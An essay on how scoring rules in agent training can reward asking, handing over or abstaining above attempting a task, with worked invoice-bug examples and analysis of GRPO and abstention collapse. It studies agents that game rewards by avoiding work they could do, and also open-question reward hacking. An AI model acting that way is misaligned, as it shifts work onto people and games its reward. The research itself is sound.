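# Rewarding AI agents for asking: when a question becomes a way to avoid hard tasks

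## How a question can end a task with a safe score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a database or a web browser. Developers train many agents by letting them attempt tasks and scoring each attempt. They also have to score attempts that end early because the agent asks a question, passes the work to a person or says that it does not know. If stopping early scores better than an attempt that will probably fail, the agent may learn to hand over tasks it could have done, leaving a person with the work and the responsibility for it.

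Take a coding agent with a hard bug: an online shop prints the wrong date on some of its invoices. The agent has read the code and tried a few changes without success. It can submit a patch that fixes the dates, which earns 1 point. It can submit a patch that leaves the dates wrong or breaks something else, which costs 1 point. Or it can write "I have found several possible causes. How would you like me to proceed?" and stop there, for 0 points. Suppose its patches would work three times out of ten. Submitting one then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the question wins by 0.4 points while the invoices are still wrong. If the patches worked six times out of ten, submitting would earn 0.2 points on average and the question would lose. (The success rate at which the two tie is the break-even probability, here 50%.)

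The agent may be right to stop, since a bad patch to a billing system can cost far more than an engineer's afternoon. But the scoring doesn't count the engineer's time, so the agent earns 0 points for asking whether or not stopping was the right choice. If the engineer spends five hours on something the agent would have got right with another twenty minutes of testing, the question was avoidance, because the agent could have done the task at less total cost than the engineer.

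### Episodes, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the scoring, and the reward is the number that the attempt earns. The policy determines the agent's next move given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the policy is the probabilities of the next words or the next tool call. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) applies the same scheme to conversations. The agent acts on the history of the conversation, the environment responds, and a reward for the whole conversation arrives when it ends. Training shifts the policy toward moves that led to high rewards. It therefore makes questions more frequent if they have tended to come before good scores, without teaching the model what a question is for.

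Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method for language models. As *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model produces a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and responses below it less likely. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the invoice bug, seven are failed patches with a reward of −1 and one is a question with a reward of 0. The average is −0.875, so the question is the only response that training makes more likely. If one of the seven patches had worked and received +1, the average would be −0.625, and training would still make the question more likely, though by less than the working patch.

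The training objective in *TruthRL* also contains a KL penalty, which grows as the model's behaviour moves away from where it started. This discourages a model that seldom stopped to ask before training from doing so often, though a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Clarifying questions, handovers and abstentions

An agent that stops before finishing a task may be doing one of several things. With the invoice bug, it might ask a clarifying question, such as whether invoices should carry the customer's local date or the shop's, and then use the answer to write the patch. It might instead assign the bug to an engineer, which is a handover (many authors call it escalation). Or it might report that it does not know what causes the wrong dates. This is an abstention, the natural response for a model that cannot answer a factual question.

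Clarifying questions, handovers and abstentions differ in who is left with the work. After a clarifying question, the agent still has the task, and the person has spent perhaps a minute answering. After a handover, the person has all of the work. After an abstention, the task is unfinished, and someone else has to take it up or drop it.

The research literature does not distinguish these very well. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses "selective escalation" for what are really clarifying questions, since its agents have to finish the task after asking. Work on factual errors sometimes counts a request for more context as abstaining. A developer who applies a scoring rule from one of these settings to another may therefore reward unintended behavior.

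A terminal question ends the episode, so the agent gets its score without finishing the task. Whether a question is terminal probably affects the incentive more than how the question is worded. The invoice agent's "How would you like me to proceed?" was terminal only because scoring followed at once. If the shop owner had replied "fix it, please", the agent would have faced the same bug with the same 30% chance.

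Several agent environments send the agent back to work after it asks a question. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model plays a customer, and the agent handles the customer's request under a company's rules. The agent is scored by comparing the final state of the database with the correct state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes an environment for business tasks in which the simulated user answers questions but cannot close the conversation. The episode ends only when the agent signals that it has finished or the user reaches a limit of ten follow-up turns.

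Under rules like these, a clarifying question improves an agent's expected score only by making the task more likely to succeed, whereas a terminal question replaces the task's outcome with a score of its own. The turn limit could create a similar loophole if running out of turns scored better than a failed attempt, because an agent could then avoid the lower score by asking questions until it reached the limit. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* shrinks the reward as questions accumulate, which helps with stalling but does little about a single question that ends the task.

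### Why designers pay for asking

If asking earns nothing, agents tend to guess. Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of necessary information in each, such as how long a pit stop may last and still count as "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. Given all the information in advance, four leading models of early 2026 solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks within three tries. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved between 5% and 39%, and no model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. In these tests of clarifying questions, the agents asked too little or asked about the wrong things.

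An ordinary pass-or-fail score does not correct this well, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that confirmed it. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained a model with a reward for the questions themselves. The model gains 0.3 points for each question that identifies a real gap and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also receives the share of gaps it found as a reward. None of these terms depends on whether the code works afterwards, so this is full credit for asking, although the agent can keep working after it asks.

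The best-known argument for rewarding models for abstaining concerns factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin with the usual way of grading language models, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model with no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a date and no chance if it abstains. Whatever the model believes about the right answer, some answer has a chance above zero of being correct, so abstaining is never the best response.

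Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave some. SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and pass if their patch passes the tests, was among the nine. Developers use such scores to help choose data, training methods and finished models, so they end up with models that are more likely to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

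Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions of existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. They want the target stated because no single penalty suits every use, and a model can adjust to a penalty it is given.

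*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, calls this an "open rubric" and adds that deducting 3 points for an error creates the same incentive as deducting nothing and awarding 0.75 points for abstaining. In general, a penalty of *L* corresponds to an abstention credit of *L*/(1 + *L*), so penalizing failure and rewarding stopping create the same incentive on different scales.

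The argument against all-or-nothing grading seems right to me for factual questions, where an honest "I don't know" is often the most useful answer a model can give.

 (Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled. It should read: "The argument against all-or-nothing grading seems right for factual questions, where an honest 'I don't know' is often the most useful thing a model can produce.")

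Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, but their proposal is harder to apply to agents. A model's chance of knowing a birthday is more or less fixed when the question arrives, while an agent's chance of fixing a bug depends on how long it keeps trying. Rewarding low confidence can therefore also reward giving up early.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with the penalties stated. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues reasonably interpret this as overconfidence. They did not train any models on these scores, but if a developer did, a model could easily improve its score by not answering at all.

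### Credit that nobody intended

Kalai and colleagues give credit for abstaining explicitly. A developer can also give it by accident, most simply by scoring an abstention as zero and a wrong answer as negative. Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They describe the abstention as neutral, but by the equivalence above, it has the same effect as half marks. They wanted that effect for "I don't know". If a developer copies the rule for a coding agent and counts questions to the user as abstentions, the agent gets the equivalent of half marks for asking a question and leaving the bug unfixed.

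A milder version can arise when an agent is scored at each step. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating business tasks, rewards an agent as the database gets closer to its target state and deducts points when an action breaks a company rule. A message to the user doesn't change the database, so by that formula it scores 0. An agent that expects to break rules therefore scores higher by sending a message, although one that can do the task still scores higher by doing it.

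Some developers have a second language model grade the questions, but this judge may give high scores to questions that only sound careful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask clarifying questions on an agent's behalf in τ-bench. When the reward was a judge's score for question quality, the agent completed 13.2% of tasks on average, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked. The whole loss came from airline tasks, which the training had not covered; success on retail tasks rose slightly. There were only 50 airline tasks and the drop amounts to about three of them, so this is weak evidence of harm, but better evidence that a highly graded question need not improve the result.

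Deng and colleagues warn that if a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model gets its reward without learning to ask well. They trained with a stricter simulated user who gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. *InfoPO* (2026) uses the term "open-question reward hacking" for a related risk, in which a model keeps asking things like "Could you tell me more?" because long replies raise its reward.

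*UserProxyBench* (2026) measured how talkative users affected an agent that was not being trained. With these users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions in successful episodes, for the same reward. So talkative users do not always lead an agent to ask more. Training on those episodes would reinforce earning full reward with less investigation.

Finally, a benchmark can count inaction as success. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct final database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing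 passes only 5 of 115 retail tasks. Refusing an impossible request is correct, but the score doesn't distinguish an agent that checked the fare rules from one that did nothing. An agent that asked a question and stopped would also leave the database unchanged, so it could expect to pass more than a third of tasks like the airline set.

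## When handing a task over scores better than trying it

Whether a developer gives credit for asking on purpose or by accident, its effect depends on how it compares with the rewards for success and failure. Let a successful attempt earn 1 point, a failed attempt lose *L* points, and a question that ends the task earn *a* points. If the agent would succeed with probability *p*, trying earns on average

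*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*.

Asking earns *a* whatever *p* is. Trying therefore has the higher expected reward only if

*p* > (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For the invoice bug, *L* was 1 and *a* was 0, which gives 50%. Other values give these results:

| Penalty for failure | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
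| *L* = 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *L* = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| *L* = 3 | 75% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| *L* = 9 | 90% | 92.5% | 95% | 97.5% |

Half a point for asking moves the break-even probability from 0% to 50% when failure is free, but only from 90% to 95% when failure costs 9 points. The second change looks minor. However, an agent that would have accepted a 10% risk of failure now accepts only 5%. In general, the largest risk of failure worth taking is (1 − *a*)/(1 + *L*), so half a point for asking halves it at every penalty. If asking earns a full point, no attempt is worth any risk at all. (A negative *a*, which is a price for asking, lowers the break-even probability instead.)

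### Chow's reject rule

This calculation is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. A person often classifies the rejected inputs by hand, so the reject option was an early form of handover. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its usual modern form. A correct classification has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. The system should reject an input when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − *c*.

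Subtracting each reward from 1 and dividing the result by 1 + *L* gives Chow's costs, with success costing 0 and failure costing 1. If *a* is 0, asking costs 1/(1 + *L*), and Chow's threshold becomes *L*/(1 + *L*), the same as the break-even probability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this expression for a language model that can answer a question or say "I don't know". The confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose is the same expression solved for the penalty.

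With credit for asking, the cost of rejection becomes (1 − *a*)/(1 + *L*). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the same ratio in its general version of Chow's rule, which has separate costs for correct, wrong and rejected classifications. Since only this ratio affects the best decision, He and colleagues can rescale the rewards to keep training stable. At a target of 90%, one of their rescaled versions changes the rewards from 1, 0 and −9 to 0.1, 0 and −0.9.

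Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which no real system has. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn against using it when a system estimates its confidence from data, and prefer to choose the threshold from measured rates of right and wrong classifications. The result from He and colleagues is also idealized, as they acknowledge. With a 90% target, a model that knew its chances and followed the rule would be right on at least 90% of the questions it answered, but a trained model may fall short. Models can also have thresholds that nobody gave them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%.

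The loss from a rejection is also hard to determine. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, notes that an application may supply the losses from errors, while those from rejections are generally unknown. Hendrickx and colleagues add that researchers usually assume the loss from a rejection is constant, even though it may vary in reality. A constant is probably close enough when a clerk reads smudged digits that a machine has rejected. But one handover from an agent may take a person a minute and the next five hours, so no constant credit is right for both.

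### Effort and avoidance

Trying also takes effort, and an agent can often choose how much. If the effort of an attempt reduces the reward by *e* points, the break-even probability rises to (*a* + *L* + *e*)/(1 + *L*). In training, effort can affect the reward in several ways. A length penalty deducts a little for each token or step. A turn limit makes slow attempts fail. Discounting multiplies the reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step that passes before it arrives. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a success after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 points, while a question asked at once keeps its full credit. If that credit is 0.5 and failure carries no penalty, the agent needs about an 83% chance of success for a 50-step attempt to match the score for asking, compared with 50% without discounting.

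To see how this can go wrong, suppose that automatic tests now catch bad patches before they reach the online shop, so a failed attempt at the invoice bug carries no penalty and *L* is 0. The agent can make a quick try by changing the most suspicious line of code. This works 40% of the time and takes almost no effort, so it is worth 0.40 points. The agent can also make a careful try by reproducing the fault and testing each possible cause. This works 80% of the time but loses 0.35 points for effort, so it is worth 0.45 points. If a question that ends the task earns 0.5 points, the agent scores best by asking.

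Suppose the engineer who receives the bug fixes it 95% of the time, and the engineer's time is worth 0.6 points. The handover is then worth 0.35 points. The careful try was the best option, and even the quick try was better than the handover. The agent asked only because the credit for asking was 0.15 points more than the handover was worth.

We can use the same numbers to tell whether a handover is avoidance. For each attempt, we add the effort it takes to the expected loss from failure, where leaving the bug unfixed loses 1 point. The total is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 points for the careful try and 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 for the engineer's work. The agent's best attempt has the lower total, so this handover is avoidance. Avoidance in this sense doesn't require a dislike of hard work, since an agent that does whatever earns the most reward will also hand over the bug.

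Handing over a different bug might be sensible. If the quick and careful tries worked 20% and 60% of the time, they would be worth 0.20 and 0.25 points, both less than the engineer's 0.35. Handing over the original bug could also be sensible if the engineer had fixed the same fault last week and could do it again with effort counted as 0.1 points. So nobody can identify avoidance from the agent's message or how often it asks without also knowing what the agent could have achieved and how much effort the handover required of the person.

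The agent would have kept working on the original bug if the credit for asking had been below 0.45, or if there had been no charge for effort, because the careful try would then have earned 0.8. A developer who adds a length penalty to save computing costs can therefore cause avoidance without changing the credit for asking. If the penalty is larger than the real cost of the computing, the agent will also hand over tasks it could have done carefully at little cost.

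*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a theoretical paper, includes a penalty for asking for help in the agent's payoffs. The agent gains when it acts on a task within its competence, suffers a large loss when it acts on a task where its incompetence is disastrous, and incurs a fixed penalty whenever it escalates. If it escalates a task it could have done, it incurs the penalty and also misses the gain, which Qian calls "the self-inflicted tax". The fixed penalty corresponds to a negative *a* in the formula above.

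Qian also points out that avoiding disaster is too easy a test, since an agent that escalates everything never loses more than the penalty for asking for help. Qian therefore measures how much better an agent does than one that always escalates. This seems a good baseline for handovers in general, because an agent that hands over everything can look safe while doing no work. But Qian sets the same penalty for every task, so the model doesn't distinguish a one-minute handover from a five-hour one.

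Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, includes the agent's remaining effort and the helper's chance of success. Under Shaikh's simplest rule, the agent compares escalating now with finishing the task itself. It should escalate if its chance of success is below

*q* − *g*/*L* + *r*/*L*,

where *q* is the helper's chance of success, *g* is the cost of escalating, *r* is the cost of the agent's remaining work and *L* is here the whole loss from a wrong final answer. For the careful try, with that loss at 1 point, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.70. The agent's chance is 0.80, so it should continue. In Shaikh's paper, the helper is a larger language model, and a developer can usually look up what a call to one costs. It is harder to put a price on an engineer's interrupted afternoon.

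### Scoring a handover by what the person does

An agent that receives a fixed credit for handing over a bug gets the same score whether the person fixes it or makes it worse. Research on learning to defer removes this problem by scoring each handover on the person's actual result. Madras and colleagues proposed the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed its theory in 2020. Both papers study classifiers that either label a case or pass it to an expert.

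In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025), a model that labels a case itself loses 1 point if the label is wrong. If it defers, it loses a fixed amount for consulting the expert, plus up to 1 point if the expert's label is wrong. The version by Madras and colleagues uses a smoother measure of error, which makes training easier, but it still penalizes a deferral for the expert's error. Under this kind of scoring, a model gains nothing by deferring a case on which the expert does no better than the model.

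Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that if consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer exactly when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Under this rule, the agent would wrongly hand over the invoice bug, because the engineer succeeds 95% of the time and the agent at most 80%. Pugnana and colleagues observe that most work on learning to defer sets the penalty to zero, which counts the person's mistakes but ignores their time. With a penalty of 0.6, the handover would be worth 0.35 points and the agent would keep the bug. So learning to defer prevents avoidance only if the developer also penalizes using the person's time.

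Predicting where the person will do better is also difficult. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and has information that a medical AI system can't access. They show that a model deciding when to defer has to distinguish the cases it handles better from those the person handles better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the model can't observe. With agents, the person's results are also harder to collect. A developer can gather an expert's labels for thousands of images in advance, but can score the handover of a hard bug by its actual result only if an engineer fixes the bug. Developers would probably have to estimate the person's result and cost instead, which brings back some of the guesswork in choosing a fixed credit.

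Pugnana and colleagues have a different objection to learning to defer. In the standard setup, either the model or the expert makes the whole decision, even when each has half of the relevant information. In their example, each case has two yes-or-no features, and each of the four combinations has its own label. The model sees only the first feature and the expert sees only the second. (In an emergency room, these might be the patient's vital signs and what the patient has told the doctor.) Each can rule out two labels but has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. Deferring can't raise the expected accuracy above 50%, whichever cases the model passes on. But if the expert tells the model the second feature, the model is right every time.

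In the terms used here, a clarifying question scores better than a handover. The example is artificial, since Pugnana and colleagues chose the features so that neither party could succeed alone, but many real tasks have a somewhat similar structure. The shop owner knows which date the invoices should carry but can't write the patch, and the agent can write the patch but doesn't know the date. If we deduct 0.05 points for the owner's time in answering one question, and the answer raises the success rate of the quick try from 40% to 90%, the attempt scores 0.85 points, compared with 0.35 for handing over the bug and 0.45 for the careful try.

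Even a useful question takes up the expert's time, and Pugnana and colleagues mention that emergency physicians already face frequent interruptions. They therefore limit the share of cases in which the model may consult the expert. Under this limit, the best policy is to ask where the expert's information is expected to reduce the error most. A model that is very unsure should not ask if the answer wouldn't help it, whereas under Chow's rule low confidence is reason enough to reject a case.

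### Stopping in the middle of a task

The calculations so far assume that the agent decides whether to try only once, at the start, but an agent can also give up halfway. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, analyse this for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each token, the model can either continue or stop and collect a fixed fallback reward. They propose that the model stop as soon as its expected reward from continuing falls below the fallback reward. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so, leaving aside the KL penalty, that expected reward is the probability that the final answer will be correct. Their rule is therefore the break-even rule with *L* = 0, applied at every token.

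Davidov and colleagues prove that a model with exact estimates of its chance of success will earn at least as much under this rule as it would by always finishing, and at least the fallback reward. They describe this reward as the usefulness of the fallback, which might be a human expert or a more capable model, but they also treat it as a setting that controls how often the model stops. The proofs hold for any value, including one that overstates the fallback's usefulness. Suppose the reward is 0.5 but the engineer's help is worth 0.35. If we ignore the effort still to come, the agent will abandon attempts with a 40% chance of success when it should have finished them.

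The agent can also lower its own expected score by stopping too early. Suppose its chance of success has fallen to 45%, the fallback reward is 0.5, and one more quick test will show whether it has found the right part of the code. If it has, its chance rises to 85%, and if not, it falls to 5%. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 45% and under the rule the agent stops. But if it runs the test, it can continue after a good result and stop after a bad one. It then expects (0.85 + 0.50)/2 = 0.675 points, compared with 0.5 for stopping at once. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting" and acknowledge that a rule that decides later can sometimes do better for this reason.

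Shaikh's fuller rule accounts for this value by working backward from the last step. At each step, the agent compares escalating with continuing for one more step and then choosing again. Waiting matters more for agents than for a model that only writes out its reasoning, because an agent keeps getting new information from test results and error messages. A low estimate near the start of a task is therefore a poor reason to hand it over, as long as the next step takes little effort and is likely to be informative.

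Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity at each token. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% right when it always answered. When it stopped on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. The estimates clearly contain useful information. But the model now solved only about 6 of every 100 problems instead of 16, so it gave up more than half of its correct answers. Stopping on 90% of problems is an extreme setting, and the experiment measured only abstention; nobody took over the unfinished problems. Still, an agent can score well on the tasks it attempts while giving up most of the work it could have done.

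### Agents that learn from a mentor

A separate body of theory covers how an agent can learn safely when some mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has to choose between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it may then be unable to undo the choice. They therefore let the agent consult a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The agent takes that action and carries on with the task, so consulting the mentor is much closer to asking a clarifying question than to handing the task over.

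The method for avoiding disaster starts from an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action at each step and occasionally consults the mentor at random. The agent checks whether the current situation is close to an earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer. As it collects answers, fewer situations are unfamiliar, so it asks less often.

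Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this approach, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. A fixed credit for asking doesn't push that share down, because the agent earns the same amount for every question.

However, a number of questions that grows more slowly than time can still be large. One of the bounds is proportional to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with *n* = 1, or 3% of the steps, and more than 500,000 with *n* = 10. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But in a complicated environment, the guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the mentor will have much less work.

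The proofs also depend on strong assumptions about the mentor. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a class simple enough for the agent to learn, and must answer every question before the agent acts. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar ones, and the agent must be able to recognize unfamiliar situations. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor.

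According to Plaut and colleagues, two earlier theories (Maillard and colleagues, 2019; Kosoy, 2019) assume a finite number of possible situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Kosoy's agent can eventually surpass its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one.

Plaut and colleagues' theory measures the burden on the mentor only by the number of questions. A question that takes ten seconds to answer counts the same as one that takes an afternoon, and the mentor is never tired, careless or busy. Plaut and colleagues keep the number of questions separate from the agent's performance, noting that they could combine the two but that "it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff parameter". That parameter would set how much each question counts against the agent's performance, and it is the same number that a developer has to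 choose when setting *a*.

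## Why training can go past the break-even point

An agent that knew its chances exactly would follow the break-even rule. Training can produce behavior far from that rule because it gradually makes each response more or less likely, without calculating expected rewards.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives a simple example with "I don't know" answers. The experiment used the training method of Wei and colleagues, with 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. At −1, abstaining was no better than being wrong, and the trained models answered almost everything. At −0.9, the break-even probability is only 5%, so a model should abstain only when it has almost no chance of being right, yet the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Rewards of −0.75, −0.5 and 0 raise the break-even probability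 to 12.5%, 25% and 50%, but the share answered changed little further.

### The answer-or-abstain gate

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses *L* points for a wrong one and earns 0 for abstaining. They assume the model first decides whether to answer, with probability *u*, and only then writes the answer. As before, answering earns an average of *m* = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L* points, which is positive only when *p*, the probability of a correct answer, is above the break-even probability.

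Training acts on *u* through its log-odds, *v* = ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)), which the network computes and which can take any value. For a single question, the push on *v* is

*u*(1 − *u*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

The term *m* comes from the reward, and the other term comes from the KL penalty, which has weight *β* and pulls *v* back toward its starting value *v*₀. The factor *u*(1 − *u*), which Che and colleagues call the saturation factor, multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. So once the model rarely answers, neither the reward nor the KL penalty changes the gate much.

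The effect of the reward fades because a model that hardly ever answers hardly ever receives the reward for answering. The weakness of the KL penalty is more surprising, since developers often rely on it to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. But the penalty for giving up answering altogether is finite. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, it is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With a typical weight of 0.01, this takes about 0.02 points off the reward, while a single wrong answer can cost several points. (A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, but developers don't normally use that one.)

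### Three conditions for collapse

Saturation by itself only slows training down, because its factor is never negative and so can't turn a push toward answering into a push toward abstaining. Che and colleagues show that if every question had its own gate, the model would approach the break-even rule as the KL penalty's weight shrank. In their analysis, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, that all questions share a gate with a limited range, and that abstaining is a separate action with its own score.

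Suppose the penalty is 4.5 points, which puts the break-even probability at 82%. Of every 100 training questions, 80 are hard, and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right. The other 20 are easy, and its chance on each is 95%. Answering a hard question earns −3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one earns 0.73. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.15 points over all 100, compared with −2.36 for answering everything.

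The model has one gate for all 100 questions. In the analysis, the gate multiplies a confidence signal between 0 and 1 by a weight and adds the same offset for every question. Che and colleagues call this a bounded readout. The quickest way to lose fewer points on the 80 hard questions is to lower the offset, but this also makes the model less likely to answer the 20 easy ones. To keep answering only the easy ones, the model needs a large weight on the confidence signal, but that weight grows more and more slowly as answers become rare.

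Meanwhile, the average reward goes up. If the model halves its probability of answering every question, its average reward rises from −2.36 to −1.18 points. As that probability approaches 0, so does the average reward. This is 94% of the improvement the best policy would bring, so a developer who looks only at the reward would see a successful training run. Coverage, however, has fallen to 0% instead of 20%. Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks no faster than 1 divided by the training time, up to logarithmic factors, so the reward curve also flattens as it would in a finished run.

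A better confidence signal doesn't necessarily stop training from going past the break-even point. In simulations with a penalty of 4.5, the best policy would have answered 3.5% of questions with a weak signal, 26% with a medium one and 47% with a strong one. The trained policy answered none in all three cases. It can eventually start answering the easy questions, because the weight on the signal keeps growing, but the time this takes rises exponentially with the weight required. With a weak signal, the simulated model still answered nothing after 10 million units of training time.

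The gate exists only because abstaining is an action with its own score. Che and colleagues remove it by making the model always answer and report its confidence. They apply the threshold only when people use the model.

Answering often loses points on average. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a 2025 leaderboard for factual knowledge that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, where at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models scored below zero. They infer that training these models with the same rule would at first push them to abstain more. This inference depends on the models abstaining below a sharp confidence threshold, which Che and colleagues assume but don't show.

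### How GRPO can replace the penalty

The analysis so far uses the plain expected reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the penalty the developer chose.

If seven of the eight responses in a group abstain and the eighth is a wrong answer with a penalty of 4.5, the rewards are seven zeros and −4.5. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer gets a normalized score of (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49 = −2.65. If the eighth response is a right answer, which earns 1, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the normalized score is +2.65. The two scores are equal in size, as they would be if the penalty were 1. A penalty of 9 or 50 would also give the wrong answer a score of −2.65, because its reward is the only one that differs from the rest.

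When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, although the scoring rule requires 82%. When answers are more common, GRPO still favours answering above 82% and abstaining below it, though with a different strength. Training thus pushes the model to abstain on a question with a 70% chance of success when answers are common, and to answer it when they are rare. If the question has its own gate, the model ends up answering it in roughly one response per group. The group size then determines how often the model abstains on such questions, although the developer meant the penalty to determine this.

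Che and colleagues tested this by training only a small gate on a confidence signal from a real language model, with answers they had graded in advance. When answers were rare, the push on the gate was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty stopped mattering fell by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

The same arithmetic probably explains the abrupt drop when the abstention reward rose from −1 to −0.9. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's reward is only 0.1 higher than the others, but its normalized score is again +2.65, the same as if the abstention reward were 0. A developer who gives a very small credit for asking may therefore get much more asking than expected.

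Some versions of GRPO discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new groups to replace them. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent collapse. Each training step changes the model more, but filling a batch takes proportionally more responses, so the reward's effect per generated response stays the same.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained whole models to answer short factual questions or abstain. About 80% of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to start with one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They used RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization couldn't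 be the cause of any collapse.

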